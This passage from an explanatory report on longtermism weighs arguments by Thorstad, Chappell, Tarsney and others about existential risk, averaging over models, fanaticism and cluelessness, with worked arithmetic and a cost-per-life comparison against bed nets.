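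Growth in value lowers the credence required. If value grows quadratically and the risk falls to 0.1% after two centuries, the cut is worth about 32 million v, so a 3% credence in that combination is enough to bring the average to roughly a million v. The average should also include models in which risk never falls. At a constant 20% risk, a millionfold jump in value after five centuries made the cut worth 33,000v, so a 1% credence in such a jump adds 330v. That is about 200 times what the same credence in a fall in risk to 0.01% adds (own arithmetic).

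### Chappell's objection

In an October 2025 blog post, *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued that critics of longtermism often forget to average across models. He built on a point Ord and two colleagues made in 2010: if someone argues that a disaster has a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is wrong may be much larger than that probability. Similarly, a model that implies low stakes and deserves 99% credence can't show that the *expected* stakes are low, because one credible model with extremely high stakes is enough to make them high, even at 1% credence, unless another possibility is bad enough to cancel it out.

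Chappell applied this to Thorstad's working paper, which concludes that pessimism may count against the importance of reducing existential risk because the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false". But a hypothesis that is probably false can still account for most of the expected value. To reach Thorstad's conclusion, Chappell said, a critic has to show that the most favourable model is vanishingly unlikely.

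He is right that the argument has a gap. The gap remains in *High risk, low reward*, where Thorstad infers from the hypothesis not being well supported that pessimism threatens the astronomical value thesis. A poorly supported hypothesis might deserve a credence of one in a thousand or one in a trillion, and for the largest falls in risk, the conclusion depends on which credence it deserves.

But Chappell's 1% isn't enough for every version of the hypothesis. For example, a 1% credence that risk will fall to its natural level, about 0.01% a century, gives the 1.7v calculated above. A 1% chance that the constant-risk model is wrong also isn't the same as a 1% chance that the time of perils hypothesis is right, because the first 1% includes the chances that risk will rise, fall only to 1% a century, or fall and then rise again.

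### Bentham's Bulldog's estimate

Bentham's Bulldog made a similar argument in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (7 December 2025). He supposed there was only a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no risk, and only a 10% chance that, if an action prevented one catastrophe, nothing else would kill everyone before humanity got there. Together these suppositions make reducing risk 100 times less valuable. He thought this hardly mattered when the future might contain 10⁵² people, because even a 0.01% chance that this figure is right gives an expected number of 10⁴⁸.

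At 20% risk a century, his second 10% already assumes that the perilous period lasts no more than about ten centuries (own arithmetic).

He also criticised resisting large numbers in general by supposing that a future's probability falls in proportion as its value rises, so that the two cancel. He argued that nobody can be certain that probabilities behave like this, and that even a little doubt leaves the expected value enormous. But suppose someone is almost certain that the probabilities do cancel, and gives one chance in a million to a view on which a fall to one in 100 million deserves 1% credence. That doubt adds only 0.016v to the value of the cut (own arithmetic). A little doubt is enough only if the future it allows for is large enough to make up for both small probabilities.

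A commenter noticed that the case for reducing risk had changed. The usual version is that dangerous technology threatens an enormous future, and the new one adds that the same technology, used well, could remove nearly all other risks. The commenter thought many people, including funders, would find the new version less attractive, and that people who don't believe in superintelligent AI would have little reason to accept it.

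### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad replied to both writers in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, posted on his blog Reflective Altruism on 26 December 2025. He accused them of a "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone gives a challenged claim a modest probability without much new evidence, then relies on the enormous stakes to argue that even a modest probability is enough.

Thorstad's first objection was that anyone can do this with any claim. Pascal's wager is the argument that we should believe in God because there is some chance of an infinite reward. Critics reply that there might equally be a god who punishes believers. Thorstad invented a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He said the right response is to argue that this future is implausible. He put its probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and said that claims about a safe future need the same scrutiny.

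Thorstad then listed what the most favourable versions of the time of perils hypothesis require. Existential risk must be very high now, perhaps 10–20% this century. It must fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, then stay low without exception for a million or even a billion years. Very high estimates of the value of reducing risk often also depend on large growth in population and welfare and on a low chance that the future is bad. He thought it far from obvious that this combination deserved a credence near 1%, or even 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵.

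Modest disagreements about these claims can become very large when the probabilities are multiplied. Suppose one pessimist gives a 30% chance that risk will fall within two centuries, a 20% chance that the fall will be large enough if it happens, and a 20% chance that it will last if it is large enough. The combined probability is 1.2%. A second pessimist who gives each of the three a 1% chance gets one in a million. With a later risk of one in 100 million, the safe period adds about 19,000v for the first pessimist and 1.6v for the second (own arithmetic).

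The claim that risk is high now shouldn't count against the hypothesis in this debate, because pessimists already accept it. The claims are also connected, because whatever lowers the risk 100,000-fold, such as a stable world order with very good defences, may also keep it low. So the probability of each claim has to be estimated assuming the earlier claims are true, and the product of these probabilities may be much larger than it would be if the claims were unrelated.

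Thorstad also said that very low probabilities are everywhere. Countless strong claims about the distant future are incompatible with each other, so most must have tiny probabilities. This is correct, but the number of futures we can describe doesn't determine how likely any one of them is. At most a hundred incompatible hypotheses can each have a probability of 1% or more, and a broad one, such as a lasting fall in risk for any reason, covers many detailed ones. A commenter on Thorstad's post compared the time of perils hypothesis to a prediction of cars on Mars in 2120, and the endless carols to a prediction of a particular kind of robot there with a particular nickname. People in every generation will also want to avoid extinction, whereas hardly anyone will work towards endless carols.

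Thorstad's last objection was that small credences erode the advantage of large stakes. Suppose the cut is worth 1.6 million v if everything goes well. If a defender answers one objection with "there is still a 1% chance", that value falls to 16,000v. Answering a second objection the same way reduces it to 160v, and a third to 1.6v (own arithmetic). Thorstad calls his strategy "shedding zeroes". He thinks several objections together may remove longtermism's advantage, though he doesn't expect any single one to refute it.

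How many times a defender can discount the value of the future depends on their starting estimate. If we count the value of the present century, v, as ten billion lives, Bentham's Bulldog's 10⁵² lives are worth 10⁴²v, and we would have to multiply by 1% 21 times to bring that down to v (own arithmetic). But the 10⁵² figure comes from a model in which people settle space and fill it with happy minds, and that model needs a credence too. Defenders also shouldn't count the same doubt twice. For example, someone whose 1% already includes the chance that safety won't last doesn't need to discount for that chance again.

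### The comment thread

Chappell replied the same day that he had expected the comparison with Pascal's wager. He had made an exception for opposite possibilities that cancel out, and he didn't think a future of endless carols was remotely as credible as the time of perils. He also said that Thorstad had misread him, because the 1% was an illustration and the post was about how to reason under uncertainty, not a case for any particular credence.

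Thorstad answered in the thread that his academic readers already understand how uncertainty works. He doesn't state his own probability for the time of perils hypothesis in papers because the arguments there wouldn't justify a particular number, and he called the case for it inconclusive to let readers make up their own minds. That is reasonable for a journal article, but it means that readers can't derive a low expected value from the article without supplying their own probability for the hypothesis.

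They disagree about how much credence a large, lasting fall in risk deserves, not about the arithmetic. Both accept, at least for the sake of argument, that expected value is an average over models, and both accept that the average should include bad futures as well as good ones. If someone gives 1% to a good future in which the action is worth 1.6 million v and 0.5% to an equally bad one, including the bad future lowers the average from 16,000v to 8,000v (own arithmetic).

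They also disagree about who has to justify their probabilities. Thorstad says that strong claims have trivial probability until they are supported by extensive argument. On 29 December, Chappell objected that this treats Thorstad's starting point as neutral. Chappell finds Shulman's case for lasting stability reasonably plausible and Thorstad's own assumptions implausible, such as the assumption that people won't settle other star systems within two thousand years. He added that refusing to give a probability amounts in practice to giving a probability of zero.

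Neither rule about the burden of proof produces a credence. A person who finds the evidence for a model thin might give it 10%, or one in a million, and the choice changes the model's contribution to the average by a factor of 100,000. Another commenter warned that people tend to assign weights without thinking about the stakes. Suppose 60% of seven-year-olds say that gravity weakens with the second power of distance, 20% say the twentieth and 20% say the two-hundredth. The average of their answers is a power of about 45. Even if we give each wrong answer only 3.3%, the average is still about 9, although physicists have overwhelming evidence for 2. This is a good warning against giving every model a few per cent by default. But physicists can rule out the other powers by measurement, and nobody has comparable evidence that risk a thousand years from now will be high or low.

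The same commenter pointed out that a long future can be plausible without being easy to bring about. In his extreme example, an action that removes all extinction risk for ten years might delay extinction by only a second. Chappell answered that other actions might delay it far longer, and that these would provide the expected value. Both points fit the model. If half the catastrophes an action prevents this century happen in the next instead, the gain from the safe period is half as large.

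Some people doubt that we should use a single credence. In a comment on Chappell's original post, Anthony DiGiovanni objected that averaging works less well for people whose credences are imprecise. Suppose someone can say only that their credence in a fall to one in 100 million lies between one in a million and 1%. The value of the cut then lies between about 1.7v and 16,000v, and there is no fact about which figure to use (own arithmetic). If a rival project is worth 500v, this person may have no preference between it and the cut, even if one is made slightly better.

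### Uncertainty about a constant risk

Averaging helps the pessimist only if the models differ in more than the level of a constant risk. On any constant-risk model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, so the average over any number of such models is also fv. Someone who is sure that the risk is constant, but has no idea whether it is 40% a century or one in a billion, should therefore value a one-tenth cut at 0.1v.

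This is easy to miss because uncertainty does make the *future* more valuable. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 39.9% in every century or 0.1% in every century, for an average of 20%, as in the running example (own arithmetic).

| | High-risk world | Low-risk world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk per century | 39.9% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Percentage points removed by a one-tenth cut | 3.99 | 0.01 | 2 |
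| Value of surviving this century | 2.5v | 1,000v | 501v |
| Value of the cut | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Multiplying the average risk cut of two percentage points by the average value of surviving, 501v, gives about 10v, which is a hundred times too high. This is because the cut prevents many catastrophes in the high-risk world, where survivors don't last long, but almost none in the low-risk world, where they have a long future.

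The mistake is even easier to make when we write the uncertainty as a forecast. The risk never changes in either world, but if humanity survives this century, we should become more confident that we live in the low-risk one. Our forecast of the risk in each century, given survival to its start, therefore falls from 20% now to 15% in the next century, 11% in the one after, 0.5% in the tenth and 0.1% in the twentieth. This forecast looks just like a time of perils, but the one-tenth cut is worth 0.1v, not the 12.5v it would be worth if the risk really fell along that path (own arithmetic).

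Under Chappell's post, the commenter tobycrisford compared someone who gives the time of perils hypothesis a probability of 10% with someone who gives it 10⁻²⁰. The second person sounds wildly overconfident. But if we ask both for the risk in the 50th century, assuming humanity survives until then, the first person has to give a tiny number and becomes the one who sounds overconfident.

They needn't be, because survival would itself be strong evidence that the risk had fallen, as with the sleeper who wakes in the 41st century. If they think today that the risk is 90% likely to stay at 20% forever, and the risk after a fall would be 0.01%, they would still forecast a risk of only 0.015% for the 50th century (own arithmetic).

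The reader withdrew the objection for a different reason. Surviving N centuries is evidence that the risk per century is low, so a forecast of about one in N for the Nth century is not overconfident. Even a risk that declines this slowly gives the future infinite expected value. This argument is correct about the value of the future, but it doesn't show that reducing *present* risk is worth much, because the forecast can decline in this way even when the underlying risk is constant.

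An earlier example shows how much this matters. If the risk really falls as 20% divided by the century's number, the one-tenth cut is worth about 10,700v over ten million centuries. Someone who is sure the risk is constant but unsure of its level can make the same forecast for every century. Their credences would have to follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.8, which gives about a 23% chance that the risk is below 0.1% a century and a 17% chance that it is above 50%. For them, the cut is worth just under 0.1v (own derivation).

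Beckstead's estimate that humanity has at least a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years is therefore not enough by itself to defend the astronomical value thesis. A 1% chance of ten million centuries makes the future worth at least 100,000v. If those long futures all begin with a 20% risk this century, the one-tenth cut is worth at least 2,500v. If the risk was tiny from the start in all of them, they add less than 0.001v to the value of the cut (own arithmetic). Defending the thesis requires a probability that both humanity has a long future and a serious danger threatens it now.

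Published risk estimates may themselves be averages over different kinds of worlds. *Extinction risk and longtermism* treats superintelligent AI as a danger we may face only once, but also points out that such AI might turn out to be impossible. Suppose we change the high-risk world in the table so that its 39.9% risk lasts for one century and then drops to 0.1%. The average risk this century is still 20%, but the one-tenth cut is now worth 20v, nearly all of it from the high-risk world (own arithmetic). The post gives a 5–10% chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival. Its author called this a subjective judgement when asked why not 0.5% or 50%, and said that 0.5% seemed too low. The figure helps the pessimist only to the extent that it describes worlds where risk is high for a century and then falls.

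In a comment on the post, Chappell criticised Thorstad for neglecting uncertainty about models and praised Tarsney for averaging over possible levels of the risk that persists in the far future. Uncertainty about this persistent risk is the helpful kind, because the risk can be very low even if the present danger is high.

### Averaging absolute reductions

Uncertainty about a constant risk seems to matter more for absolute reductions. Removing d percentage points is worth dv/r, and the average of 1/r can be very large if there is any chance that r is tiny. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% in every century, and an action removes one percentage point. The formula gives 0.05v in the first case and 10v in the second, for an average of about 5v.

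But nobody can remove one percentage point from a risk of 0.1%. The action can remove at most the whole 0.1%, and doing so is worth v. The correct average is therefore no more than about 0.53v (own arithmetic). Very low risks raise the average of 1/r the most, but they also leave the least risk for the action to remove.

This limits the argument in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that, if we find Stern's rate of 0.1% a year and Ng's rate of 0.01% equally credible, addressing any particular existential risk becomes significantly more valuable than it would be at Stern's rate. This is true for a small enough risk. Surviving this century is worth about 10v at Stern's rate and 100v at Ng's, so removing half a percentage point of risk is worth about 0.05v and 0.5v respectively, or 0.28v on average. For an action that removes two percentage points, the same method gives 1.1v, which is more than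 removing *all* of this century's risk could be worth. Ng's rate leaves only one point to remove, so the average is at most 0.6v (own arithmetic).

Someone might reply that they know of a danger with a 1% chance of killing everyone this century, whatever the other risks are. The total risk this century is then at least 1%, so any model with a much lower later risk implies that the risk falls. If they give 1% credence to a risk of one in 100 million per century from next century on, removing the danger is worth about 10,000v (own arithmetic). They can legitimately use that figure, but it depends on the time of perils hypothesis, so they have to defend giving 1% credence to an actual fall in risk.

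## Deciding how much weight to give very small probabilities

Under expected value theory, a model we give a tiny credence can determine the result if the stakes under it are high enough. Many people think it shouldn't. Tarsney gave an example showing how much the case for longtermism depends on such small credences.

### Tarsney's two grants

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney imagines a philanthropic organisation that can spend $1 million on either public health in poor countries or lowering existential risk, for instance through research on pandemics. He bases the value of the health grant on an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000. He counts each life saved as 30 years of healthy life, so the health grant provides about 10,000 healthy years, which is the benchmark the existential risk grant has to beat.

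Tarsney uses *d* for the amount by which spending a million dollars on survival raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation will exist in the year 3022. He assumes that if everyone worked only on survival for a thousand years, they would raise that chance by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *d* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney thinks this is much too low, because early spending should achieve more than average. He also cites an estimate that $100 billion could reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, which implies a *d* of at least 10⁻⁷, five million times higher.

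The grant's effect also has to last. Tarsney uses the term *exogenous nullifying event* for anything that later makes it irrelevant whether humanity survived until 3022. One example is another catastrophe, which would destroy the civilisation that the grant had saved. Another is the arrival of a replacement. If humanity had died out, a new intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or aliens might settle our part of the universe. If such events happen at a constant rate of λ a year, the grant's effect has a chance of e^(−λt) of lasting t years beyond 3022. The grant is then worth

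d × ∫ (value of civilisation in year t) × e^(−λt) dt

In the *steady state* model, humanity stays on Earth for up to 500 million years, and each year is worth six billion healthy years of life, about the same as a year now. In the *cubic growth* model, people start settling other stars in 3022 and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star. The table shows the value of the risk grant under each model, as a multiple of the value of the health grant. The conversions to centuries are this report's own calculations.

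| Nullifying events per year | Chance of one in a century | Steady state | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.01 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% | 1.2 | 450 billion |

(The 2022 draft gives ten times as much in the bottom right cell, because of a slip that makes stars outside the Milky Way ten times too dense.)

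With cubic growth, the two grants break even at a rate of 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% a century. Tarsney considers this rate high but plausible for the distant future. In the steady state model, they break even at about 1.2 in 100 million a year. The yearly chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth might alone exceed that, so the risk grant could be the worse choice even if humanity were perfectly safe after 3022.

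If events that cancel the grant's effect continued at 20% a century, the risk grant would be worth only about 1/50,000 of the health grant, even with space settlement (own arithmetic). But this depends heavily on Tarsney's cautious figure for *d*. Suppose the grant raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion instead, and future life on Earth was worth 100 times as much as today. Even without space settlement, the risk grant would then be worth more than the health grant at any rate below 0.6% a year, and 20% a century is only about 0.22% a year. However, a pessimist's figure for *d* would have to account for the risk in later centuries. If a catastrophe is averted this century, humanity has a 13% chance of surviving the following nine at 20% risk each (own arithmetic).

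### Spreading credence over the rate

Tarsney doesn't choose a value for the rate. He is reasonably confident that it is below 1% a year, but sees no clear reason to rule out rates as low as 10⁻²⁰. He also avoids giving it a full probability distribution, because the answer would depend on the distribution's extremes, where he could only guess. Instead, he proposes minimum credences and argues that anyone who went below them would be overconfident:

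- one in 1,000 that humanity will settle space, if it survives until 3022;
- one in 1,000 that the rate will then be one in a million a year or lower;
- one in 100 that settlers will travel at 80% of the speed of light or faster;
- one in a million that each star will support the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy lives, through computers that use its whole energy output to run digital minds.

The last three assume that humanity settles space. He gives the remaining credence to much less favourable assumptions, including a rate of one in 1,000 a year.

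The small credence in space settlement alone barely raises the value of the risk grant, which is still worth only about 1/80,000 as much as the health grant. Adding the small credence in a low rate makes the risk grant worth 47 times as much as the health grant, because a one-in-a-million chance of being worth 47 million times as much has an expected value of 47 health grants. With all four minimum credences, the risk grant is worth about 160 billion times as much. Nearly all of that value comes from futures with both a low rate and enormous numbers of digital minds, to which Tarsney gives a combined credence of one in a trillion.

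An anonymous reviewer told Tarsney that their credence in the digital minds might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A credence that low would remove almost all of the 160 billion but leave the 47, which doesn't depend on digital minds. The rate therefore matters most to a cautious longtermist.

Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust if we only aim to maximise expected value, but whether it relies on tiny probabilities depends on the facts. To measure this, he asks how much probability he would have to remove from the best and worst possible results of each grant before the health grant had the higher expected value. On his cautious assumptions, the answer might be as little as 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who puts *d* at about 10⁻⁷ and thinks space settlement, low rates and the rest are each more likely than not might have to remove 10⁻⁸ or more. So the case for longtermism may rest on plausible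 claims that nobody can establish, or on a willingness to act on minuscule probabilities.

### The case for accepting long odds

*Fanaticism* means letting tiny probabilities of enormous value outweigh likely, moderate benefits. It is surprisingly hard to avoid, even though the name makes it sound obviously mistaken.

Suppose we can save a thousand people for certain. We might reasonably give this up for a 99% chance of saving a million, and give that up for a 98% chance of saving a billion. Suppose each further offer multiplies the number of lives by a thousand and the chance of saving them by about 0.99. After 2,000 swaps, we would have about two chances in a billion of saving an unimaginable number of people, and would almost certainly save nobody (own arithmetic).

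In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that we have to accept one of three unwelcome conclusions. We can accept the final gamble, which they call recklessness. We can be timid and refuse one of the swaps, however large the next prize, even though the chance of winning would be only slightly lower. Or we can give up transitivity, the principle that if each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.

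Expected value theory is reckless. Someone who finds the final gamble absurd may take the argument as a reason to reject the theory, but every alternative has drawbacks too. Greaves and MacAskill say that research on non-fanatical decision theories is still at an early stage, so nobody can confidently settle the question. They also say early results suggest that the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism may be too great.

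### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The philosopher Bradley Monton chooses timidity. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, he proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Philosophers call this *Nicolausian discounting*, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. Monton argues that without it, we would accept some gambles that would very probably leave us poor and close to death for no good reason.

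Suggested thresholds for ignoring small probabilities differ enormously. The Marquis de Condorcet put the threshold at around one in 100,000, and the mathematician Émile Borel put it at one in a million. Monton's threshold is 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, about the chance of tossing 51 heads in a row (own calculation).

Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring improbable possibilities makes decisions depend on how we divide them up. Any threshold has this problem, because we can describe the same danger in more or less detail. Suppose a house has a one-in-3,000 chance of catching fire next year. The chance of a fire starting in any particular second is about one in 100 billion (own arithmetic). If we ignored every chance below one in a million, we would insure against "a fire next year" but not against the same fire described second by second.

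We can avoid this with tail discounting, which ranks the possible results from best to worst and ignores only the extremes, as Tarsney does in his measure. All the fires are about equally bad, so they count together. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this kind either leads to verdicts about as fanatical as those it was meant to avoid or produces cyclic preferences. A person with cyclic preferences prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so they would always rather have an option other than the one they chose. Varying the threshold with the situation leads to the same dilemma.

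These objections show that thresholds have drawbacks, but they don't show that we should accept every long shot. A person might still find it less absurd to draw an arbitrary line than to give up everything for two chances in a billion, though they could no longer claim that ignoring small probabilities is simple common sense.

### Two probabilities and their product

People who ask whether reducing existential risk is fanatical may have in mind either the probability that an action prevents a catastrophe or the probability that the future it saves is vast. The first probability is not tiny in the running example, because cutting the risk from 20% to 18% has a one-in-fifty chance of preventing a catastrophe.

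Greaves and MacAskill's reply to the charge of fanaticism concerns the probability of preventing an existential catastrophe. They note that people wear helmets and seat belts even though cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries only about a one-in-a-million risk of death. Spending by society as a whole could have a higher chance than that of preventing a catastrophe. They suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI.

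The comparison with wearing a helmet shows that acting on a one-in-a-million chance isn't necessarily fanatical. Because helmets are cheap, it doesn't show how much we should give up for such a chance.

An action achieves something astronomical only if it prevents a catastrophe *and* the future turns out to be vast. Thorstad's doubt, in his December 2025 blog post on the nontrivial probability gambit, is about the probability that both happen. The claim that the future will be vast depends on other strong claims, such as a lasting fall in risk. The table multiplies the two probabilities for three actions (this report's arithmetic).

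| Action | Chance of averting catastrophe | If the chance of a vast future is 1% | If it is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut this century's risk from 20% to 18% | 2 × 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Tarsney's $1 million | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

Spending the billion dollars passes Borel's threshold if we count only the chance of averting a catastrophe. If we also require a vast future, and give that a 1% chance, it fails Borel's threshold but still easily passes Monton's. Tarsney's grant passes Monton's threshold only if we leave out the probability of a vast future. Thorstad adds that longtermists are unsure about philosophical claims, such as which theory of decision-making is right. He thinks that if we multiply by those credences too, the probability could fall below even Monton's threshold.

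All these comparisons assume that the threshold applies to the *difference* an action makes. The result may change if we apply it to the outcomes themselves. Suppose humanity has about a 0.5% chance of a vast future with or without the $1 million grant. None of the thresholds on the list is high enough to rule out that future. The grant makes it very slightly more likely, and someone who ignores only improbable outcomes would still count that increase. So anyone who uses a threshold to argue against small donations has to explain why it should apply to the effect of one donor's action.

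Tarsney uses *stochastic dominance* to decide when we may ignore very small probabilities. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. Even someone who rejects expected value can agree that we shouldn't choose a dominated option.

A long shot normally can't dominate a small, certain benefit. But this can change because we are very uncertain about how much value there is in the rest of the universe. If total value could fall anywhere in a huge range, a small benefit makes it only slightly more likely to pass any given level, and a tiny chance of an astronomical benefit may raise that likelihood more. By Tarsney's approximation, the long shot dominates if its probability is greater than the certain benefit divided by the width of the middle half of that range.

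For Tarsney's two grants, that width would have to exceed the value of about 50 trillion health grants, which by this report's calculation is roughly what humanity would produce in 83 million years at today's level. In the 2022 draft, Tarsney isn't sure our uncertainty is that large and treats the choice as borderline. In a later version, he thinks it probably is, but says other reasonable estimates could reverse the result.

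### Infinite value

Some futures might contain infinite value, for instance if people found a way to survive forever or create infinitely many happy minds. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that if the chance of this is above zero, the expected number of happy minds is infinite. Multiplying infinity by one in a million, or by 10⁻¹⁰⁰, still gives infinity, so every finite consideration becomes irrelevant.

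If the future could be infinitely good, we can't use expected value to compare one reduction in risk with another. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% has infinite expected value, and so does cutting it to 19.999%. Even an ordinary act like going to lunch has infinite expected value if it leaves any chance of an infinitely good future. If there is also some chance of an infinitely bad future, we have to subtract one infinity from another, and the expected value is undefined.

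We could rank actions by how much they raise the chance of an infinitely good future. A larger cut in risk would then rank above a smaller one. But raising that chance by one in 10³⁰ would also rank above saving everyone alive today, and finite benefits would only break ties. Since almost any action might change the chance by a tiny amount, our decisions would depend on guesses about effects that nobody can estimate.

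The problem can arise even if every possible future has finite value. Suppose the future has a one-in-two chance of being worth 2v, a one-in-four chance of being worth −4v, a one-in-eight chance of being worth 8v, and so on. The running total of the expected value is v, then 0, then v again, and never settles (own example). Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* discusses how expected value theory could leave us never able to compare our options, which he finds absurd. A risk-sensitive theory might make them comparable again, but he doesn't ultimately endorse that solution.

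Tarsney avoids infinite values by ending his calculation when the last stars burn out, in about 10¹⁴ years. He sets aside speculative physics that might let civilisation continue, and says including it would probably raise the expected value of longtermism and strengthen the worry about fanaticism. That is a sensible limit for a model, but someone who gives even a tiny credence to endless survival can't use it to avoid the problem unless they are willing to ignore that credence.

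### If the future might be bad

A long future makes survival more valuable only if we expect that future to be good. Suppose, in the running example, that risk falls to 0.01% per century after two perilous centuries, so the cut to 18% is worth about 160v. If the safe period has a 40% chance of being as bad as it would otherwise be good, the cut is worth about 32v. At 49% it is worth about 3v, and at 51% it does about 3v of harm. Lowering the later risk to one in 100 million per century makes these figures about 10,000 times larger, including the harm (own arithmetic).

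In the preprint *Axiological Cluelessness*, which has not been peer reviewed, Kruus (2025) argues that we may know too little to say whether the distant future will be good. Well-known calculations by Bostrom, Beckstead, and Greaves and MacAskill assume that people will on average have good lives for between 100 million and ten billion years, and largely leave out the welfare of other beings. Forecasters can't make reliable predictions anywhere near that far ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reports that, in his own research, the accuracy of experts' political forecasts declined towards chance within about five years. Kruus expects even the best forecasters' accuracy to fall to chance in less than a century.

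He also draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict history, because its course depends on what people discover, and nobody can predict a discovery in full without already having made it.

Kruus distinguishes two degrees of ignorance. Under *strong* cluelessness, we know nothing about the value of the distant future, and our evidence that it will be good exactly balances our evidence that it will be bad. He finds that reducing existential risk is then less cost-effective than certain global health charities. Under *weak* cluelessness, we know so little that we should account for our ignorance in our decisions, and the comparison depends on how many people we expect to live in the future.

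Strong cluelessness would remove nearly all the value of the cut in the running example. If we treated everything after the first ten centuries as worth zero on average, the cut would be worth about 0.16v instead of 160v (own arithmetic).

The evidence about forecasting doesn't establish strong cluelessness. Tarsney points out that in Tetlock's data, the accuracy of expert predictions falls towards chance but remains significantly above it. We can also have some idea of the average even when we can't predict the details. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day a century from now, but July in London will probably be warmer than January. Popper's argument shows that we can't predict particular discoveries, but it doesn't show that people will use them for good and for harm equally often.

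Tarsney had already replied in 2022 to a similar argument, that civilisations may drift between good and bad institutions or moral norms, so humanity might last for a very long time without remaining good. He takes this worry seriously, but says the expected value of survival would be extremely close to zero only if the good and bad possibilities cancelled almost exactly, which would be an improbable coincidence.

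A defender of strong cluelessness could answer that the balance reflects our evidence rather than the world, so it requires no coincidence. Someone who knows nothing about a coin gives heads and tails equal chances, even if the coin is biased. But we know something about people. MacAskill argues that they sometimes help others for its own sake but rarely harm them for its own sake, which is a reason for optimism. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept this but reply that it is easier to harm than to benefit, so accidents and the side effects of what people do for themselves and those close to them are more likely to do harm. They also doubt that concern for the distant future will become a permanent value while people remain partial to themselves and those close to them.

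The two arguments support opposite conclusions, and it would be surprising if they balanced exactly. When the stakes are large enough, even a slight imbalance matters a great deal. With a later risk of one in 100 million, the cut would be worth about 32,000v if the chance of a bad future were 49%, and would be about equally harmful if the chance were 51% (own arithmetic). So weak cluelessness doesn't remove the astronomical stakes, but it can leave us unsure whether they count for or against survival.

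Tarsney's minimum credences don't address this doubt. When he includes the enormous populations of digital minds, he has to assume that in all the less extreme cases, the value of settling a star is not negative on average. Without that assumption, a small chance of a wonderful future does not guarantee any minimum for the total expected value.

Imprecise credences can make it unclear whether reducing risk does good or harm, as well as how large the benefit is, as discussed earlier. If someone can say only that the chance of a bad future is between 40% and 60%, the cut in risk in the running example is worth anywhere between −32v and 32v (own arithmetic).

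## Comparing the result with other ways of doing good

To compare a multiple of v with protecting children from malaria, a donor needs to know how many lives v stands for and what the action costs. Suppose v is ten billion lives, about the number of people who might live over a century. For the cost, *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives the illustrative lower bound mentioned earlier, that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe.

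### Lives and dollars

Multiplying that chance by the value of surviving this century gives the number of lives the money saves in expectation (own arithmetic).

| Risk per century | Value of surviving this century | Lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 5v | 500,000 | $2,000 |
| Stays at 0.1% | 1,000v | 100 million | $10 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 8,000v | 800 million | $1.25 |
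| Falls next century to 1 in 100 million | 100 million v | 10 trillion | 0.01 cents |

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life. At that price, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. The AI spending saves more lives in every row of the table, but only two and a half times as many if risk stays at 20%. GiveWell's figure is five years old, but even a large change would affect the ranking only in the first row.

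The one-in-100,000 chance has much weaker support than GiveWell's figure. Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They get one in 100,000 by multiplying two guesses: that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Expert surveys, which tend to give between 1% and 10%, support the first guess, but nothing comparable supports the second. In an earlier draft, quoted in the critic's essay *Against longtermism*, they simply supposed the same one-in-100,000 chance.

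If existential risk stays at 20%, bed nets do better if the true chance that $1 billion prevents a catastrophe is below one in 250,000. If risk falls to one in 100 million next century, bed nets do better only if that chance is below one in five trillion. The estimated chance could also be too low. A pessimist who puts the risk from AI at 10%, as Ord does, and accepts that $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes would estimate the chance at one in 1,000. Even if existential risk stays at 20%, that implies a cost of $20 per life (own arithmetic).

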